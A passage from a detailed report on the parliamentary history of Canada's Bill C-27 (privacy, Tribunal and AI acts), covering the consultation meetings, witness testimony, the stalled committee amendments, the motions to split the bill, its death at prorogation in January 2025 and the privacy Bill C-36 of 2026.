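Champagne answered complaints about consultation by telling INDU that there had been more than 300 meetings on the bill with academics, businesses and civil society. The committee asked for a list. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto who signed all three open letters, sorted its 314 entries into categories. The Hill Times reported his results, which add up to 313:

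| Type of meeting | Number | Share of 314 |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 216 | 69% |
| Government officials | 39 | 12% |
| Academics | 28 | 9% |
| Questionable | 15 | 5% |
| Civil society | 9 | 3% |
| Individuals | 6 | 2% |

The "questionable" meetings were those that Clement thought were irrelevant to C-27, did not involve a stakeholder or were not really consultations. Someone else might classify a few entries differently, but that would hardly change the ratio of 24 meetings with business to every one with civil society. On 7 February, Perkins wrongly told the technology companies that most of the meetings had been with academics and think tanks.

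The first meeting on the list took place on 23 June 2022, a week after the government introduced the bill, so none of these meetings could have influenced the original text. Tim McSorley of ICLMG met an ISED official that August but did not count the meeting as consultation, because the government had already written the bill.

Turnbull defended the process on 14 February by pointing to the 300 meetings, the 86 witnesses INDU had heard by then and the 59 written briefs it had received. The government and Parliament had listened to many people, and some of what they heard had an effect. Foster told INDU that the amendment separating the duties of developers from those of companies using their systems reflected Amazon's comments. But the list supports Clement's complaint that ISED heard mostly from business. Clement didn't think this was malicious. He thought ISED had gone to the people it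 already dealt with.

Less evidence supports a stronger claim by Balsillie and colleagues, that the government consulted only the AI industry before introducing AIDA. The four companies' testimony suggests that even large parts of the industry had no say at that stage.

### The case for passing AIDA

Some witnesses thought that waiting for a better bill was the bigger risk. AI Governance & Safety Canada's *Feedback on the Minister’s amendments and updated recommendations* (2024) told INDU that Canadians "do not have the luxury of waiting for another bill", because companies were racing to build AI smarter than humans. The organization praised the amendments and asked for five more changes:

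1. Define high-impact systems by what they can do, such as deceive people or modify themselves, as well as by their intended use.
2. End the exemptions for government, national security, political parties and open-source AI.
3. Let the commissioner make regulations, with oversight from Parliament.
4. List the kinds of companies that the act regulates in a schedule, so that regulators can update it.
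5. Identify the person in each company who is legally responsible.

Shee also wanted Parliament to pass the act, but with "significant amendments". He said collecting, labelling and preparing data made up 80% of the work in AI, and that AIDA largely left this work out. He told INDU about a 15-year-old in Pakistan who did data tasks for as little as one cent each. He proposed that companies disclose how they obtain and label their data and whether they have checked for child or forced labour.

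The best-known supporter was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of the AI institute Mila. On 5 February he told INDU that he supported AIDA "broadly" and that an imperfect law was better than no law or a long delay (INDU, *Evidence, Number 108*, 2024). He thought AI could surpass humans within two decades, and possibly within a few years. Because AIDA would not be enforced for about another two years, he wanted some rules to apply immediately, starting with a government register of the most powerful systems. He also wanted developers to show that such systems were safe before finishing their training.

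Perkins replied that Parliament might not return to the subject for five to ten years, so a bad law could last a long time. Bengio's answer was to keep the act general and let regulators adapt the details. That could work for technical standards, but regulations could not easily fix a flaw in the act itself, such as a commissioner who worked inside the department promoting AI. Even some witnesses who wanted quick action were concerned about the commissioner's independence. Catherine Régis, a law professor who testified with Bengio, called for a more independent commissioner, and Curran liked the idea of one who reported to Parliament.

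Turnbull told Bengio that some people wanted to split the bill and redo AIDA, and asked whether Parliament should start over. Bengio said regulation was urgent and did not mention a split. His testimony supports passing an AI law soon, but he gave no reason to keep it in the same bill as the privacy acts.

### Two claims about the witnesses

Some MPs made the witnesses' opposition to AIDA sound stronger and more uniform than it was, for example by claiming that six out of seven witnesses had rated the act one out of ten. Conservative MP Ryan Williams had asked for ratings at the 2 November hearing, and openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #94 for Industry, Science and Technology* records the answers. Konikoff and McSorley gave AIDA a two. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada gave it a one, or "generously a one and half". Sam Andrey of The Dais, a policy institute,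 said "maybe a three", and Hatfield put it between a three and "an undeciphered symbol".

John Lawford of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre answered for himself and his colleague Yuka Sai, joking that they each gave it a one, "so two". At most three of the seven witnesses rated AIDA one out of ten, counting Lawford's answer as two ones and rounding Polsky's down. The ratings were still very low, but four of the six organizations on the panel had signed the September letter, so the panel was not typical.

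The other claim, that witnesses had answered a "resounding" yes when asked about splitting the bill, may have been true of one panel but not of INDU's witnesses as a whole. INDU's *Evidence, Number 096* (2023) records that a week after the ratings, two lawyers, Alexander Jarvie and François Joli-Cœur, used their opening statements to propose changes to AIDA's definitions and scope, without asking for it to be removed from the bill. Shee wanted the act passed, and Bengio did not address a split when Turnbull raised it.

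## Stalled committee work, the last motions and the end of the bill (April 2024 to January 2025, and since)

### Thirteen meetings and no finished clause

INDU began amending the bill on 8 April 2024 and last worked on it on 26 September. By then it had not finished any clause and had never reached AIDA. The Parliament of Canada lists 13 meetings on the bill in this period, but INDU spent part of several of them, and apparently all of one, on other business.

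Progress was slow partly because the first clause the committee considered was so long. Committees leave a bill's short title, clause 1, until the end, so members started with clause 2, which contained the entire CPPA and ran from page 3 of the bill to at least page 56. The chair, Joël Lightbound, told members on the first day that they had 156 amendments to it, according to openparliament.ca. The first, a minor government correction about a schedule, passed 6 to 5, with the Bloc supporting the Liberals and the NDP joining the Conservatives (House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings*).

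Conservative MP Brad Vis then proposed copying the bill's preamble into the CPPA, so that the fundamental right to privacy would appear in the act itself. The preamble also included two statements about AI systems, so the amendment would have put language about AI into the privacy act, even though the Conservatives wanted to keep the two subjects apart.

On 15 April INDU debated one NDP amendment to the definitions and then set it aside. The committee made more progress on 29 April. House of Commons minutes show that members defined a minor as anyone under 18, adopted a definition of profiling, and agreed unanimously that personal information includes inferred information. If a retailer inferred from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant, that inference would therefore count as her personal information.

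By September, INDU was debating an amendment that began near the bottom of page 5. The committee had done slightly more work than the page number suggests, because definitions affect everything that follows and this amendment would also have changed many later pages. But it still had more than 50 pages of the privacy act left before it could begin on the Tribunal act, and AIDA came after that.

### Was financial data sensitive?

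The committee spent parts of four meetings on the definition of "sensitive" information. On 29 April Vis moved a definition that included ethnic origin, political opinions, health, biometric data, passwords and financial data. A Conservative colleague later told the House that companies mishandling sensitive information would face greater penalties. He also linked the issue to open banking, which lets customers share their bank records with other financial companies, and argued that people should control who sees those records.

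The list posed a practical problem because treating all financial data as sensitive could have brought much ordinary business under the stricter rules. Any shop that keeps records of its customers' payments holds such data.

INDU debated the definition on 1 and 6 May without voting on it. On 22 May members accepted a change from Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc that made the test whether people generally have "a high expectation of privacy" for the information. Rick Perkins then replaced "includes" with "may include" before the list, added data revealing a person's location, and corrected "social security" to "social insurance", the Canadian term. According to House of Commons minutes, the committee adopted the result 11 to 0. Financial data stayed on the list but would no longer always count as sensitive.

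### The dispute over the Tribunal

Later that evening Ryan Williams moved an amendment that INDU never finished considering. It would have let the Privacy Commissioner fine a company directly, after giving the company a chance to respond. The company could then have asked a court to review the decision. The amendment would have removed almost all of the Tribunal's work on penalties and appeals.

The NDP also wanted the Commissioner to have this power. Brian Masse expected governments to fill the Tribunal with Liberal and Conservative appointees. He compared it to the competition tribunal, which he said had made the Competition Bureau pay $10 million towards the legal costs of the telecommunications company Rogers after the Bureau opposed its takeover of Shaw. His NDP colleague Charlie Angus told the House that, according to the Commissioner, the Tribunal would have made it impossible to rule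 against Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from people's photos. Angus's claim seems too strong, because the Commissioner would still have investigated companies and issued orders, even if companies could appeal.

ISED officials continued to defend the Tribunal, according to a headline in The Wire Report, a trade publication. The usual argument for such a body is that the office that investigates a company should not also decide its fine. The amendment only partly addressed this concern, because a court on judicial review generally checks whether a decision was lawful and reasonable rather than deciding the case again.

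The Wire Report also predicted the Tribunal was unlikely to survive INDU, where the opposition parties could outvote the Liberals 6 to 5. Masse thought the Bloc agreed with him about the Tribunal, though he said he was not certain.

On 27 May Perkins proposed a change to one paragraph of Williams's amendment, and INDU was still debating it when it returned to the bill on 19 September. Ryan Turnbull told members on 23 September that he had hoped to set aside the Tribunal amendment for a while. But according to openparliament.ca, the rules would have required INDU to set aside the whole clause, which was the privacy act.

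### Who was delaying the bill?

Both the Conservatives and the NDP accused the Liberals of filibustering their own bill by talking to prevent a vote. In a motion on 26 September, Perkins alleged that Liberal members had done this in five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings to block amendments recommended by the Privacy Commissioner. His count of ten matches the number of meetings INDU held in April and May. Masse later told the House that the Liberals had "talked the clock out on themselves" because they did not know what to do.

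The Liberals had a motive to filibuster, since they would probably have lost a vote on the Tribunal. In December, Kevin Lamoureux came close to conceding for the government that they had done so, when he said of the filibuster on C-27 that "it was not just government members but opposition members". The official minutes list motions and votes but not the length of speeches, so they can't confirm Perkins's figure of five meetings.

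The minutes show that the Conservatives often brought up other subjects. Their motions during these meetings dealt with Canada's weak productivity, the deputy minister's speech at a business breakfast, subsidies for electric-vehicle batteries, and Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a federally funded body that gave money to clean-technology companies and faced conflict-of-interest allegations. Some of these were reasonable subjects for an industry committee, and the Bloc and the NDP supported the motions on SDTC, but the Conservative motions still used up time that INDU had set aside for C-27.

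The last meeting, on 26 September, lasted less than two hours. According to the House of Commons minutes, members began with SDTC, returned to the Tribunal amendment without voting on it, and then debated and rejected a Conservative proposal to study the government's electric-vehicle strategy. Perkins then moved his complaint about the filibuster in response to Champagne's public claim that the opposition was slowing the bill down. He withdrew it with unanimous consent, and INDU agreed instead to write to Champagne asking him to be more careful when he talked about its work.

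Three days earlier, INDU had adopted a plan to resume the bill on 21 October and work on it without interruption by other studies until it had finished. According to the House of Commons minutes, Perkins had added the words "unless otherwise determined by the committee". INDU never held another meeting on C-27. In December, Masse said the committee was still waiting for further amendments that the government had promised.

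### The motion of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, while INDU was still stuck on the definition of "sensitive", a Conservative MP asked the House to let the committee divide the bill in two. He argued that AIDA was "so flawed that it is holding up the first part of the bill" (openparliament.ca). INDU had not begun amending AIDA, so it could not be the reason members were still on the definitions in the privacy act. AIDA would have held up the privacy act later, because INDU could not send the bill back to the House until it had dealt with all three parts.

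The speech and the motion also described different ways to split the bill. The speech kept privacy and the Tribunal together and put AIDA in a separate bill. The motion put only the CPPA in C-27A and combined the Tribunal act with AIDA in C-27B.

As the bill then stood, this had the same problem as Williams's three-bill motion of 2023, because Parliament could have passed the CPPA without the Tribunal it relied on. The Tribunal had no role under AIDA, so there was no obvious reason to put the Tribunal and AIDA in the same bill.

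The wording may have been a mistake. But it would have made some sense together with the amendment Williams moved the next day to remove the Tribunal's role from the CPPA. The Conservatives could then have passed the privacy act and left both parts they disliked in the other bill. There is no sign in the speech that this was the plan.

The motion did not divide the bill. INDU met the following evening on all three parts, as before. The House apparently never gave the committee the power to split them, since Masse asked for it again in December.

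The mover also said that the government had presented 55 amendments. Masse later spoke of "over 240", and Lightbound had counted 156. These figures are compatible because they measure different things:

| Number | What it counted |
|---|---|
| 55 | amendments from the government |
| 156 | amendments from all parties to clause 2, the CPPA |
| over 240 | amendments from all parties to the whole bill, by Masse's estimate |

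If Masse's estimate was right, roughly a third of the amendments concerned other parts of the bill, including AIDA. He also told the House that INDU "went through over 200 amendments", but it cannot have voted on that many. The Tribunal amendment that stopped INDU was the ninth on the Conservatives' list. The mover in May mentioned 16 more changes, which he called both subamendments and "table-drops" (proposals that members bring to a meeting without submitting them beforehand).

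### Masse's attempt to save the privacy acts

On 10 December 2024 Masse moved that the House let INDU divide the bill, with the privacy and Tribunal acts in C-27A and AIDA in C-27B. Peter Julian, who had obtained the separate vote on AIDA in 2022, seconded the motion. According to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, Masse wanted to "rescue part of a bill" after more than two years of work. He said Parliament should never have started on AI before finishing privacy.

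Masse had an advantage over the Conservatives who had tried to split the bill before. Williams had said in 2023 that AIDA should be scrapped, whereas Masse accepted that Canada needed to regulate AI. His motion also kept the CPPA and the Tribunal together, so INDU could have settled the Tribunal dispute within one bill. But the split alone would not have settled it, because C-27A would have gone forward with the same Tribunal amendment still waiting for a vote.

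Lamoureux replied that a split "could ultimately prevent one aspect from being able to pass". He said both parts mattered to Canadians and the government preferred a "holistic approach". Splitting the bill did risk losing one part, because two bills would have needed more time in a House that was barely passing any. But keeping the parts together had put both at risk, and by then neither had moved for more than two months. Masse answered that it would not help Canadians "to flush all of this down the toilet" because the Liberals could not get their way in committee.

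The Bloc's Sébastien Lemire asked why the government had not introduced a new version of the bill after ChatGPT made the old one obsolete. Masse replied that he and Lemire had discussed a split during the committee's study as a "fail-safe", so that two years of work would not go to waste. He now thought they should perhaps have been "more forceful instead of trying to co-operate". In October 2023, the three opposition parties were still trying to fix C-27 with the government. This helps to explain why nobody asked INDU to request the power to divide the bill then, although the three parties probably had the votes.

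The debate lasted about 45 minutes. Earlier that day, members had spent three hours on a Conservative motion about a February 2022 committee report, leaving Masse little time in Routine Proceedings. Lamoureux was still speaking when the Speaker ended Routine Proceedings at 2 p.m. No Conservative had spoken, and the House did not vote on Masse's motion.

### A blocked House and the end of the session

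Lamoureux complained that the Conservatives had been filibustering in the House for seven or eight weeks. The dispute was about SDTC, which had also interrupted INDU's work on C-27. In June 2024 the House had ordered the government to hand over documents about it, which the Conservatives wanted the police to see. The Speaker found in September that the government had not fully complied, and the Conservatives kept the resulting debate going for most of the autumn. A debate on a breach of the House's privileges takes priority over government bills, so very few could advance. Lamoureux gave the example of Bill C-63, on online harms, which the House could not even send to committee.

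Because of this deadlock, C-27 would have had trouble in the House even if INDU had finished with it in October. The deadlock does not explain why INDU stopped working on the bill, because committees could still meet.

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign once the Liberals had chosen a new leader, and on his advice the Governor General prorogued Parliament. C-27 died that day, although some law-firm pages give the date as 5 January. The House could have revived the bill in a new session at the stage it had reached, but Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in March, called an election the day before members were due to return.

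The government's voluntary code of conduct for generative AI and its new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute did not depend on the bill, so they survived. PIPEDA also remained in force.

### Privacy returns without AIDA

The Liberals won the April 2025 election, and the new Parliament opened in May. On 15 June 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon introduced Bill C-36, which would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. According to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), the bill is the third attempt in six years to reform the federal privacy law for businesses.

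C-36 takes up several ideas from C-27. It would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). Champagne had proposed both as amendments to the CPPA in 2023. Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) reports that penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue.

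Bill C-36 does not include AIDA. The government had just published a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, which signalled that it would address the risks of AI through targeted legislation, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). AIDA had instead tried to cover high-impact systems in every industry with one act. C-36 would still regulate automated decision-making under privacy law, according to the AI Governance Tracker.

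The government also put online safety in a separate bill, C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which had its first reading on 10 June 2026, five days before C-36. The same commission would enforce both C-36 and the online safety rules in C-34, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. The two bills therefore have more in common than AIDA and the CPPA did. The government had insisted on a single bill in 2022, but in 2026 it was willing to introduce these two separately.

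The new commission has revived an old dispute over regulators' independence. The digital rights group OpenMedia, in *Fix Bill C-36*, welcomes the stronger privacy rights but objects that the bill would take enforcement against businesses away from the independent Privacy Commissioner. Cabinet would appoint the commission's members, and the commission would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Critics had made similar complaints about the Tribunal and AIDA's commissioner, and those complaints did not depend on privacy and AI being in the same bill.

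C-36 was still awaiting second-reading debate in late July 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) page. Rijo expected Parliament to decide the bill's fate in the fall session, after members returned in September.
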